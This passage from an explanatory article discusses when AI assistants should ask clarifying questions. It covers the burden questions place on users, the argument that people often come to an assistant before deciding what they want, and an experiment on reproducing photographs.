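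Answering questions can quickly become a burden. Half of the rounds with people ended after three answers or fewer, even though participants could earn a bonus for a good result. Herlihy and colleagues point out that an assistant could reduce its uncertainty by asking endless questions, but that no sensible user would answer them. Shaikh and colleagues add that a long series of questions can also harm privacy by leading people to reveal sensitive information that the task doesn't require.

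### When the user hasn't decided

The rule for asking assumes that usefulness, *U*, is fixed but unknown to the assistant. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) object in *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* that people often turn to an assistant before they have worked out what they want. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, then falls asleep while it floods the room.

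In one example from Jo and colleagues, a student asks for the solutions to a problem set but needs to understand the material. In another, someone asks for productivity tips because they haven't realised they are burnt out. Neither prompt looks incomplete, and a clarifying question about format or length would not uncover either need. Jo and colleagues argue that people write such prompts because they prefer quick results, don't fully know what the assistant could do for them, and find some of their wishes hard to put into words.

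When a person doesn't yet know what they want, an assistant that responds too early can create more work, because the person then has to correct the response. It can also leave them satisfied with an answer that doesn't help in the long run. A first draft may narrow their thinking. For example, an applicant who asks for a personal statement may spend the next hour editing the draft without considering a different story.

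On this view, training a model to ask clarifying questions solves only part of the problem, because it assumes that the user already knows the answers. Jo and colleagues tried two earlier methods of this kind on realistic scenarios and judged that neither gave users enough help working out their goals. They want assistants to slow people down slightly when their aims still seem to be forming, and to help them reflect on what kind of support they need.

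The experiment with photographs can't test this objection, because every participant had a fixed picture to reproduce. It does show that people leave out important details even when they know what they want, and that good questions can fill some of these gaps. Participants could look at the photograph the whole time, and a typical request was 74 words long, but the trained model's questions still improved the result.

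A user who really is undecided may only answer a question with "I don't know". Seeing a possible answer may help them more, since people often discover their preferences by reacting to examples. Some experimental interfaces show several short previews instead of one finished draft, which may reduce the risk that the first version limits the user's thinking. Questions about motives can also be unwelcome, since a student who asks for solutions may have good reasons. Jo and colleagues support their case with examples and research on human behaviour, but don't estimate how often users are undecided.
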